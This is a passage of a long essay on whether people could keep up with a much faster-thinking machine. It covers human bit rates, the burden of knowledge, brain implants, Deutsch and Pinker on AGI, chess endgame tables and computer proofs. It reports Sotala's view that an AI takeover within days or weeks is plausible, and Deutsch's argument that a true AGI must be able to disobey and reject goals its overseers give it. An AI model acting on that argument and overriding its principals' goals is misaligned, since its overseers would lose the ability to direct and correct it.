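In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. Harris's teenagers have only the advantage of speed, but he had asked about quality earlier in the conversation, when he suggested that an alien might have no more luck teaching us than Deutsch would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken.

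This makes the teenagers a harder case for Deutsch than the alien, although they are less impressive. He aims his argument from universality at minds like the alien's, and he grants that minds can differ in speed. A large difference in speed soon becomes a large difference in knowledge. Someone who met the machine at the end of its week might find it hard to tell whether it had been cleverer all along or just had more time.

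On the other hand, 19,000 years of thinking by one mind is only as much as 19,000 people do in a year, and no individual keeps up with the work of 19,000 researchers now. But unlike the researchers, the machine can take 19,000 years' worth of steps in order, each depending on the one before.

In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist argues that learning anything takes a minimum number of sequential steps, and that a learner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has. The post replies to a claim that a superintelligence could arrive at general relativity as a hypothesis from three frames of video of a falling apple. The argument gives good reason to doubt that claim, but it doesn't limit how quickly a machine can take the steps, so Harris's machine could take every one and still finish within the week. A person who wanted to understand its last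 idea would first have to learn many of the earlier ones.

Machines can also learn in parallel. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has pointed out that identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then share the results by averaging the changes to their connection strengths. People cannot do this. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that no two brains share a memory, so whatever one person learns has to leave through speech or movement and reach the next person through the senses.

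### A growing backlog

Suppose a machine produces *p* new explanations a year and a person can learn *a* of them a year. If *p* is larger than *a*, then after *t* years the person has a backlog of (*p* − *a*)*t* explanations. If the person learns them in order, they will reach the explanation produced in year *t* after a delay of *t*(*p*/*a* − 1) years. This delay grows for as long as the machine runs.

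For example, suppose the machine produces 10,000 explanations a year and a person learns 50, or about one a week. After the first year the backlog is 9,950, which would take the person 199 years to learn. After ten years it is 99,500. If the machine stopped then, the person would need another 1,990 years to catch up.

People don't have to learn everything one item at a time, though. Suppose that every 20 of the machine's explanations turn out to be special cases of one deeper explanation. This compression would leave 500 to learn each year. Ten people could then divide the 500 among themselves, or one person could learn only the 50 that bear on some problem.

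| | New explanations a year | Learned a year | Backlog after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person learns everything | 10,000 | 50 | 99,500 |
| One person, with 20-to-1 compression | 500 | 50 | 4,500 |
| Ten people share the compressed explanations | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| One person learns a tenth of the compressed explanations | 50 | 50 | 0 |

More generally, people keep up as long as *sp*/*c* is at most *na*, where *s* is the share of the output worth learning, *c* is the compression factor and *n* is the number of people sharing the work.

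Each of these approaches has a drawback. When ten people share the work, each understands at most a tenth of it, so still no one person understands the whole. To choose what to learn, people must know what matters before they understand it, so they might have to leave the choice to the machine. Compression is the most attractive because the learner loses nothing, but it works only where a deeper explanation exists and somebody has found it.

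Compression and choice together reduce the work by a factor of 200 in the example, but a machine that speeds up could also offset that reduction. If it started at 50 explanations a year and doubled its output every year, it would do so in less than eight years.

People might still keep up with the machine if knowledge also became more compressed as it grew. Deutsch's hope that one person can understand everything that is understood depends on theories getting deeper as they multiply, and mathematics offers some encouragement. Xie and Alanwar describe a study by Aksenov and colleagues of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written for the proof assistant Lean. If you keep replacing the terms in a definition with their own definitions until only the most basic terms are left, the length of the result grows exponentially with the number of layers. The definition as written stays about the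 same length however many layers there are. But the short version is useful only to a reader who already knows its terms. People also wrote and organized Mathlib for other people to use, so it may be a poor guide to how well a machine's own output would compress.

Learning is usually much quicker than discovery, too, which helps Deutsch's case. A physics student learns in three years a good part of what physicists took three centuries to work out, because textbooks leave out most of their mistakes. If people could learn the machine's results a hundred times faster than a person could have discovered them, its week of thinking would take about 190 years to learn. One day of its thinking would take about 27 years, so a person might catch up with a machine that ran for a day and then stopped. If it kept running, it would produce results 10,000 times faster than the person could learn them.

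### How fast people take things in

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in information and act on it at about ten bits a second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister explains that a fast typist could type any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and picking one takes about ten yes-or-no answers.

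To test whether the limit lies in people's fingers or their minds, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second, with little need to use his hands. A champion who memorized 1,467 ones and zeros in five minutes managed about 5 bits a second. Reading is among the fastest activities on their list, at 28 to 45 bits a second. They calculate that a person who took in ten bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would end up with less than four gigabytes.

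Two other neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, have objected that this leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture would take about 465 bits a second, using 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, ten times a second. But a person doesn't need that information to learn a machine's explanations. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that for conscious tasks the argument is "pretty airtight."

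In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interviewer suggested a rate of 50 bits a second to Deutsch, who said he didn't think the brain was that slow because it works partly in parallel. The senses do work in parallel, but there is little sign that deliberate thought does. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that the reason they can't is "a deep mystery".

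Deutsch's better point in the same interview is that people work from understanding instead of checking every option. The explanation of the seasons fits into about 200 characters, or 20 seconds of typing at Zheng and Meister's rate, and it covers every place on Earth on every day of the year. A bit rate limits how much text people can take in, but it is a much poorer guide to how much they can understand. A short explanation can still take a long time to understand. Someone can read the equations of general relativity in under a minute and need several years to see what they mean.

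The exact figure hardly matters for Harris's machine. If people could take in information ten times faster than Zheng and Meister estimate, a millionfold gap would still be a hundred-thousandfold.

### The burden of knowledge

How long people study before they contribute anything new may be a better guide to how long understanding takes. The economist Benjamin Jones reasons that because everyone is born knowing very little and learns at a limited rate, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier as knowledge grows. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), he tested this idea with US patents and the ages of about 55,000 inventors.

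Among people who first patented something between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. Solo inventors also became less likely to switch fields.

Jones found that inventors started at about the same age in every field, though he had expected them to start later in fields with more to learn. In fields with more to learn, they worked in larger teams and had narrower specialities. His explanation is that people study only for as long as it seems worthwhile, so when there is more to know, each of them learns a smaller part of it. His example is the invention of the microprocessor, a type of chip that includes the Intel 4004. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to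 the history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

This looks a lot like the backlog model, with people responding to the backlog by dividing it up. We can also use the figures to estimate roughly how much faster progress would have to be before studying longer stopped working. At 0.66 years per decade, each year of human progress adds about 0.066 years, or 24 days, to an inventor's preparation. If preparation time rose in proportion to progress, then progress about 15 times faster would add a year of preparation every year. A student would never reach the frontier, because it would move away as fast as the student approached it.

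I wouldn't put much weight on the number 15, but it is a very long way below a million.

The evidence has weaknesses. Jones got the inventors' ages by matching names and zip codes with a public-records website, and the inventors he could match weren't a random sample. Age at first invention could also rise for reasons that have little to do with knowledge, such as slower careers. Still, even *against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay that disputes the theory, lists other evidence that fits it, including older authors in academic journals, larger teams, and fewer researchers who contribute to several fields.

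### What a fast machine has to wait for

Thinking a million times faster doesn't speed up the rest of the world. If an experiment takes a week, Harris's machine has to wait 19,000 years of its own time for the result. It might invent a great many theories in the meantime, but it couldn't find out which were true.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) considers how much this would slow a machine down. He starts with human experts, who need feedback as well as practice. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, and they become very good. Intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and often never learn how it turned out, and many do little better than novices.

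Some things may be unpredictable for any mind. Sotala cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. In weather forecasting, small errors in the initial measurements grow until the forecast is no longer accurate, and a faster forecaster with the same measurements would have the same problem.

Sotala doesn't find these limits very reassuring, because a machine can get a lot of feedback from existing records. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess a grandmaster's next move, then look it up. A machine could study a vast number of games at once, and could test its ideas about human behaviour in a similar way against conversations already online. Sotala thinks a machine could master mathematics and software security with hardly any new contact with the outside world, whereas physics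 would probably need new experiments.

He concludes that, beyond trivial physical limits, there is no known minimum time a machine would need to become superhumanly capable, and that even a takeover within days or weeks is plausible. The absence of a known limit is fairly weak evidence that this could happen so fast. But his division between fields helps show where the backlog would grow. In physics or medicine, experiments would slow the machine down, and people could see the results as soon as it did. The backlog should grow fastest in subjects such as mathematics, where a machine can make progress and check it by thinking alone.

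### Would the add-ons arrive in time?

Deutsch told Patel that people could speed up their own thinking to match a faster machine, but he didn't say when. He was more careful with Harris, saying that the technology behind better computers will make better brain implants "in the long run".

Existing implants help people who have lost the use of their hands or voice, and they are slower than a healthy body. Zheng and Meister describe one from 2021 that turns imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. Another, from 2023, decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, which is about 5 bits a second by the same reckoning and half the speed of their typist. Devices that need no surgery are slower still. In a 2026 study, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with the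 Brainfingers interface and about 5 or 6 with an ordinary mouse.

Implants will no doubt improve, perhaps a great deal. But all these figures measure how fast information gets out of a brain, and someone trying to keep up with a machine needs to take explanations in and think about them. Elon Musk has said that his implant company, Neuralink, exists to give people a faster connection to AI, because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about ten bits a second, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

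Jiang (2026) makes a related argument in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. More electrodes can record more brain activity, and software can decode more of it, but the person still has to form each thought and confirm that it is what they mean. Jiang also doubts that an implant could install a skill such as playing the piano, because a pattern copied from one pianist's brain wouldn't fit another person's hands. But Jiang leaves open whether an implant could install knowledge that doesn't depend on the body, the possibility that matters most to Deutsch's reply.

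Deutsch could answer that he means faster thinking, not a faster connection. That would avoid Zheng and Meister's objection, but faster thinking is much harder to build. Extra memory is also hard to add. Sotala points out that you couldn't increase the working memory of a simulated human brain just by giving the computer more RAM. Working memory seems to depend on how the brain is organized, including how well it ignores what is irrelevant. Limited working memory may also be why people's mental simulations tend to stop at about three causes and six steps, a limit Sotala takes from the psychologist Gary Klein.

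Engineers would need to know what makes deliberate thought slow in order to speed it up, and Meister told The Transmitter that he and Zheng had found no good proposal for the cause. Engineers can build faster computers without knowing this. So Harris's order of events, in which the machine comes first, seems at least as likely as Deutsch's.

Harris suggested that people might need a superintelligent machine to tell them how to connect themselves to it. That could support Deutsch's argument, since the machine could help people catch up. But the machine would have to learn about living brains, and surgeons would have to operate on them, and neither process would become a million times faster just because the machine thinks that fast.

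An implant that arrived late would also have to let a person learn explanations faster than the machine produces them. In the worked example, suppose that after ten years an implant let one person learn 100 times faster, or 5,000 explanations a year. The machine would still produce 10,000 a year, so the backlog would keep growing. If the implant made the person 400 times faster, the backlog would shrink, and the person would catch up about ten years later.

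Deutsch told Harris that he found this order of events a bit implausible, but he was willing to suppose that bad luck had brought it about. He said the problem would then be like the difference between our values and those of our descendants in 20,000 years, which might horrify us without being wrong. Harris answered that this change would happen to people now alive. His point also applies to knowledge. We don't feel shut out by what physicists will know in 20,000 years, but it would be strange to live alongside a machine that already knew it.

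Harris then distinguished the claim that any gap between minds can in principle be crossed from Deutsch's expectations about what people will do when they build such machines. Deutsch agreed, saying that one was about what must be so and the other about "what is available to us if we play our cards right." Keeping up with a fast machine within a lifetime falls in the second category, so it depends on what people do.

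The early humans Deutsch describes had adequate brains but made little use of them, which shows how long people can take to do something they are capable of. He told Harris that humans have existed for between 50,000 and 200,000 years, and that for most of that time people improved things so slowly that nobody would have noticed any change in their lifetime.

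## Altman's quantum gravity test and whether today's AI can hold an explanation

Harris's machine thinks the way people do, only faster. Deutsch doesn't believe any existing AI thinks that way. On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked him what would change his mind.

Altman was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you* reports that his host asked about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford. Deutsch said that real intelligence means creating knowledge, not just repeating or remixing it.

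Altman answered with a hypothetical, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. A few years from now, a model called GPT-8 works out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum theory and that physicists still lack. It can also tell the story of how it did this, including "why it decided to work on that", though its output still looks like a language model's. Altman asked whether that would count as artificial general intelligence, or AGI. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

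Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering much else. But Deutsch uses "general" to mean able to create explanations of any kind, and people qualify although no one has mastered everything.

Deutsch gives more weight to the story than to the physics. In a later text, quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he writes that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". So a GPT-8 might not pass if it solved quantum gravity because somebody told it to and had no reason of its own to care about the problem.

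A language model can already write a convincing story about how it came to care about quantum gravity, since physicists have published many such stories for it to learn from. The story would be much better evidence if it matched a record of what the model had done.

### People and tools

Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations, and he calls anything that thinks a person, whatever it is made of. He considers a program that can't create explanations a tool, however capable it is.

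Deutsch's example of a tool in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* is a chess program. He says every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but in the middle of a game it might decide to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or to invent a new game. The chess program can't have any of these ideas, and Deutsch says this inability is what enables it to play.

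This is what he means by disobedience. An AGI has to be able to reject a goal somebody gave it, because part of thinking is finding better goals. He says we should aim for a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", or DATA, whereas all programs so far fit TOM ("Totally Obedient Moron"), an old teaching acronym for computers.

Deutsch uses "creativity" to mean making something that didn't exist before, even as separate parts. When Naval raised the common view that creativity is just mixing existing things together, Deutsch said that only the word "just" is false. If every idea merely recombined earlier ones, everything in a skyscraper would already have been there when our ancestors were banging rocks together. He also suspects that if Mozart were alive, an AI couldn't synthesize his next great work from the existing ones.

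However, Deutsch also told Naval that you could examine an architect's brain and drawing board under a microscope without finding where creativity happened. The same must be true of a language model, so failing to see creativity as the model chooses one word after another doesn't show that there isn't any.

If a machine is a person, it has rights. In a passage from his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks" quoted by Gizmodo, Deutsch says that treating AGIs like other programs would be "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny".

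He also uses this division to argue that no machine can hold an explanation that humans can't understand. If a machine creates explanations, it is a person, and by the argument from universality people can understand whatever it understands. Otherwise, it has no new explanations for people to miss.

### Why Deutsch distrusts tests

"Creative Blocks" also argues that nobody can define an AGI by its outputs. For a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, you can specify the correct output for every input and check the program against it. But if you want a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, you can't list the acceptable explanations, because you would have to create them first, and then they wouldn't be new.

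The essay also says that only a tiny part of thinking is about prediction. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online critique, replies that a brain has no source of information except what is built into it and what it predicts from past experience. Deutsch would say that this leaves out guessing, since somebody has to make a guess about dark matter before experience can count against it.

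Tests can also miss a person. The early humans whose brains Deutsch considers adequate would have done badly on any test of originality. He thinks creativity evolved to help people work out what their elders were doing and copy it, and that their cultures suppressed almost every other use. An AGI might also refuse to show what it can do. Deutsch illustrates the difficulty of testing disobedience with a school that has compulsory disobedience lessons and an end-of-term exam, where skipping the exam would itself be a sign of disobedience.

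In an interview for the podcast Strange Loop, released a few weeks before the Berlin event, Deutsch said that the sign of AGI would be a book or paper, rather than anything in the machine. It would explain what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it.

This can be reconciled with his "yes" to Altman, who was asking about something a machine might produce. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch shares Turing's supposition that we'll know an AGI when we see one, and denies only that this helps anyone build it. People could therefore recognize a good theory of quantum gravity without having been able to describe it in advance, as the referees of a physics journal do.

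His argument about dark matter is weaker when applied to mathematics, because a proof assistant accepts any valid proof, even one nobody has thought of. Programmers can therefore give a machine a fixed, testable goal and still get something new. Explanations have no comparable checker. A program that learned to satisfy the proof assistant might find many correct proofs, but its goal would not require them to be illuminating.

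### Pinker's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker shares much of Deutsch's optimism about progress but doubts that AGI is a coherent idea. In a 2023 podcast hosted by Walker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he describes intelligence as a gadget that solves certain problems in certain environments. He grants that a universal computer could in theory converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby. But he doesn't see why anyone would want one machine to do all that when specialized machines are much more efficient.

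Deutsch replied that his washing machine contains a universal computer. Fifty years ago it would have had a circuit board that could only run washing machines, but general-purpose chips are now so cheap that programming one costs less than designing a special circuit. Pinker said you still wouldn't want to play video games on it, and Deutsch agreed that some hardware will probably always be specialized. In software, the leading AI companies have since mostly moved toward general-purpose systems, as Deutsch's view favors, and the same model can write poems, translate and program. His picture of AI progress as ever narrower attention therefore looks dated too.

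Pinker's more important objection is that goals are separate from intelligence. He asked why a powerful computer would mind being a slave if nobody had programmed it to want freedom. It could be set to find a new melody or cure without wanting to get up and walk around.

Deutsch said he wouldn't call such a machine general, because a creative machine can't be obedient. If you had asked someone in 1900 how to produce as much electricity as people wanted in 2000, they would never have said the answer lay in the uranium atom. A machine built in 1900 that was incapable of thinking about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. Nobody can tell in advance which ideas a problem will need, so ruling any out leads sooner or later to a dead end.

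Pinker accepted this for knowledge but asked why it should apply to goals. Deutsch answered that a creative machine would have to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy, and that choosing would require values it could change.

Pinker's argument seems stronger here. Someone who wants cheap electricity can switch from steam to uranium and still want cheap electricity. Deutsch's argument shows that the smaller goals must be free to change, but not that the main goal must be. His argument is stronger for problems that change as people work on them. On Strange Loop he gave the example of a gardener, who has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and keeps guessing at it while working. Much of science is probably like this too, but proving a theorem that has already been stated usually isn't.

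If Pinker is right, a machine could create explanations and still be a tool. Its explanations would be no harder for people to understand, since Deutsch's argument that people can understand them depends on what human minds can do, not on whether the machine has rights. The machine's obedience might even help people learn them. Deutsch told Harris that fast-thinking machines would want to take people along with them, but the owners of an obedient machine could order it to stop and teach.

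The two also disagreed about consciousness. Deutsch thinks an AGI would inevitably have experiences, because there is nothing in the brain except computation. He described replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips one at a time, and said the person wouldn't notice. Pinker asked how he could be sure, since the process might be like falling asleep for the person even if an outside observer noticed nothing. Pinker thinks the question can't be decided. The answer makes little difference here, because people could follow a proof or a theory whether or not its author felt anything.

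### Does today's AI create anything?

Pinker told Deutsch that he found ChatGPT "pretty creative", and cited a poem about electrons that Deutsch had posted on his website. Deutsch replied that this was a matter of how we use words, since even a calculator can produce a number that nobody has seen before. That is true, but a poem also has to scan and make sense, so the comparison undersells the poem.

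Gustav Söderström, the co-president of Spotify, pressed Deutsch harder on Strange Loop. He argued that language models produce text that many people can't tell from a human's, so either the models do what we do or engineers have found another way of getting the same result. Söderström thought the first was the simpler explanation, because neural networks imitate biological neurons. Deutsch denied that the results are the same. He said that much of what people do is mindless, such as adding 357 to 753, and that doing such things well doesn't require creating knowledge.

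Deutsch guessed that language models let him write about twice as fast. He said they are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarizes a similar point from an earlier talk, that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. In Colwell's *David Deutsch*, a December 2025 interview for The Spectator, Deutsch said AGI was nowhere near and compared people who see human thought in language models to people who see it in their pets.

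AI systems have since settled several famous open problems in mathematics. Deutsch does not appear to have commented on these results, so his view of the systems can only be inferred. Mathematicians had already posed the problems, so solving them doesn't meet the part of Altman's test about choosing what to work on. Deutsch could therefore still call the systems tools.

That position would be harder to defend than it was in 2025, though. Deutsch told Naval that people create mathematical knowledge the same way they create knowledge of physics, by conjecture. If a person needs creativity to find a hard proof, Deutsch has to say either that the machine was creative too or that it found the proof another way. Evolution is a precedent for the second answer, because it produced wings without using explanations.

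### What a tool can put out of reach

A tool can hold an explanation in the way a book does. A language model asked why there are seasons will give the account of the Earth's tilted axis, which people worked out long ago. If it produced a new explanation of that quality, Deutsch would presumably start to suspect that it was a person. On that view, the new knowledge a tool could produce is limited to bare answers and non-explanatory knowledge, but it might produce a great deal of both.

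In *AI's black box problem*, Malone (2026) considers what happens if AI gives physicists answers that they can't, or don't, understand. Deutsch's argument is only about answers they can't understand. If they just don't understand an answer, people may not have found the explanation yet, and if the machine is only a tool, it hasn't found the explanation either.

This makes a tool harder to keep up with than Harris's machine in one respect. Harris's machine already has its explanations, so people only have to learn them, and the machine can help. People using a tool have to discover the explanations themselves, which is usually far slower than learning them. Even a tool that worked much more slowly than Harris's machine could therefore leave people with a long backlog of results they could use and check but not explain.

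Deutsch has described being in something like this position himself, with a result that a person discovered. Grover's algorithm, which the computer scientist Lov Grover published in 1996, lets a quantum computer find one entry in an unsorted list of a million in about 800 steps, while an ordinary computer has to look at about 500,000 entries on average. Deutsch said on Strange Loop that he can work through the algorithm line by line and prove that it works, but that he has no intuition for why it does.

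Textbooks explain Grover's algorithm as a series of steps that each rotate the computer's state a little closer to the answer, and some physicists may find that explanation enough. Deutsch evidently wants more. The algorithm still convinced him that quantum algorithms can't all be variants of a single method. But nearly thirty years after Grover's paper, Deutsch, who founded the field, could check the result without understanding it to his own satisfaction.

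## Chess endgame tables and a 200-terabyte proof

Since the 1970s, when computers began to solve whole endgames, chess players have had results that they can use and check but not explain. An endgame table, or tablebase, lists every possible position with certain pieces and gives the result of each if both sides play perfectly. It contains only these results, not general ideas like those that grandmasters have tried to learn from the chess program AlphaZero.

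### Working backwards from checkmate

A program builds a table by starting at the end of the game. In *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, Stiller (1996) describes this as "unmoving" pieces from checkmate, and traces the modern method to a 1965 paper by the mathematician Richard Bellman. To find all the positions that White can win, the program does the following:

1. List every position twice, once with each side to move.
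2. Mark the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark every position in which White has a move to a marked position.
4. Mark every position in which Black has at least one legal move and all of Black's moves lead to marked positions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing new to mark.

The program marks a position as a win for White if White, on move, has at least one move that leads to a known win, or if Black is on move and every move leads to one. The number of rounds it takes to mark a position gives the length of the win. The program then does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws. If a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in a smaller table it has already built.

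So people understand why the tables are right. A second program can also check them by confirming that each entry agrees with the entries one move later.

Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions in the tables by about a hundred. The full set for seven pieces, counting the two kings, dates from 2018 and took five months to compute. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the set stores 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position.

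| Pieces | Positions | Storage | Longest win found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes | 262 moves |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes | 549 moves |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 1.5 to 2 petabytes (estimate) | 584 moves |

ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports the eight-piece record, which covers only endings without pawns and counts moves to the first winning capture or checkmate. Many people had expected a win of more than 1,000 moves.

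Nobody has a complete eight-piece set. The chess website Lichess has tables for positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way. According to Lichess' *Op1*, these make up 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in real games. The tables take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes), and the two collaborators mailed them across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

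Ronald de Man, who designed the format of the seven-piece tables, has written a program that could produce the remaining eight-piece tables. He posted as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a forum thread with replies from May 2026, and reported finishing two of the 2,520 tables. He thought the largest tables without pawns might take under two weeks each. He wrote that the real problem is finding someone who would want to host two petabytes of data.

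### A win in 262 moves

In the longest six-piece win, White has a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights. Stiller found it in 1991 and counted 243 moves to the decisive capture. Later work put checkmate at move 262.

White has to begin by moving the king to e6, since every other move lets Black draw, even though the two sides aren't in contact and neither is threatening anything. Friedel (2015), in *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, quotes the chess journalist Helmut Conrady as writing that only the chess goddess Caissa knows why White must play this move. On 11 of the first 14 moves, White has only one move that keeps the win, and White captures nothing until move 254. The win takes 121 moves if Black's king starts one square to the left, and the game is a draw if it starts one square to the right.

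Friedel visited Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, while Kasparov and four top analysts were preparing for a world championship match. Friedel showed them two positions from this endgame that were twelve moves apart, where a single mistake in between would have given up the win. He asked which position came first. Kasparov burst out laughing, because there was no way to tell.

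This test was informal but good, because a player who understood how White makes progress could recognize that progress even without being able to find the moves.

The failure doesn't show that the endgame is beyond human understanding. Friedel concedes that a few decades of intense work might be enough to understand it. Players also have little reason to do that work, because the ending hardly ever occurs, and the rules let Black claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

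Chess players have learned a good deal from shorter wins. Since 1851, many had believed that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops by retreating to a fortress, a defensive setup that the attacker can't break. Computers showed that the bishops generally win, in at most 78 moves. *A Database as a Second* describes how the grandmaster Jan Timman used this finding at the Linares tournament in 1992. He and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to this ending. Timman studied published computer analysis before they resumed, and he won the game.

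Tables have also settled arguments between players. Friedrich Amelung, a Latvian player, claimed in the early 1900s that a rook and bishop should beat two knights. Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, rejected the claim in 1940. Stiller's computations largely supported Amelung, with White winning about 95 percent of positions. Amelung seems to have understood something about the ending that Euwe missed, though he couldn't have played the longest wins.

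### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving two neighbouring regions the same colour.

Suppose that some maps need five colours, and consider the smallest of them. Appel and Haken showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. They then used a computer to show that, for each arrangement, you could replace the map with a smaller one, colour that with four colours, and use the result to colour the original with four. This contradicts the assumption that the original needs five, so no map needs five colours.

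Mathematicians could follow this argument, but nobody could check every case by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning a competent person can look through it and be convinced. He thought relying on the computer brought something like an experiment into mathematics, and that anyone who accepted the theorem was changing the meaning of "proof".

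Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that we need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't what makes it a proof. This seems right, and surveying isn't a very reliable check either. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the theorem in 1879 that anyone could read, and Percy Heawood didn't find the mistake until eleven years later.

In 2005, Georges Gonthier finished checking a later version of the computer proof of the four-color theorem in the proof assistant Coq. People write the definitions and the theorem, and Coq's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Gonthier also used Coq to prove the case-checking program correct, so readers no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's software.

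They still have to trust a few other things:

- the axioms and rules of logic
- the kernel, and the computer it runs on
- the definitions, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is no use

People have to judge the definitions for themselves. For the four colour theorem, this means checking that "map", "region" and "neighbouring" have their usual meanings. That takes much less work than reading the proof, and it would take no more work if the proof were 17 million lines long.

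Gonthier's work answers Tymoczko's worry about whether the theorem is true. It doesn't make the cases any easier to understand.

### Why 7,825?

Appel and Haken designed the argument that their computer completed, but a computer produced nearly all of the argument for a problem about Pythagorean triples.

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. You can divide the numbers from 1 to 7,824 this way, but not the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

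Anyone with a computer can check in a second that a division of the first 7,824 numbers works. To show that 7,825 is too many, the computer proof had to rule out every possible division, and there are more than 10²³⁵⁵ of them.

It used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a long list of true-or-false conditions. Each number is either in the first group ("true") or the second ("false"), and each triple adds two conditions, that its numbers are not all true and not all false. The computation then went roughly as follows:

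1. **Simplify.** If a number appears in only one triple, you can always put it in whichever group breaks up that triple, so the program drops the triple. It repeats this until there are no more triples to drop, which reduces the numbers that matter from 6,494 to 3,745. Since the two groups are interchangeable, it can also put 2,520, the number in the most triples, in the first group.
2. **Split.** The program supposes that some number is in the first group, then that it is in the second, and does the same with further numbers. Each supposition has consequences. If 3 and 4 are in the same group, for example, 5 must be in the other. This produced a million smaller problems, each with between 12 and 49 suppositions.
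3. **Solve.** For each of the million problems, a solver splits further and derives new conditions until it reaches a contradiction.
4. **Check.** A separate program goes through the recorded steps, and confirms that the million problems cover every possibility.

Solving took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores, and checking took another 16,000 hours. Heule and colleagues estimated that solving would have taken about 300,000 hours with the solver's default method of choosing which numbers to split on.

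The full proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. The team compressed it to 14 terabytes and published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct the proof. At 45 bits a second, the fastest reading speed on Zheng and Meister's list, the 14 terabytes would take nearly 80,000 years to read. The program that turns the original question into true-or-false conditions is 19 lines long, so people can check that part.

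The paper gives a reason why the division fails at 7,825. If 2,520 is in the first group, every successful division of the first 7,824 numbers also puts 5,180 and 5,865 in the first group, and 625 and 7,800 in the second. So 7,825 can't go in either group, because 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

This is a good explanation, and it fits in a few lines, but it doesn't show why those four numbers always end up where they do. The only known answer to that is the computation. Heule and colleagues say that from a human point of view, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information".

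### Is there a shorter explanation?

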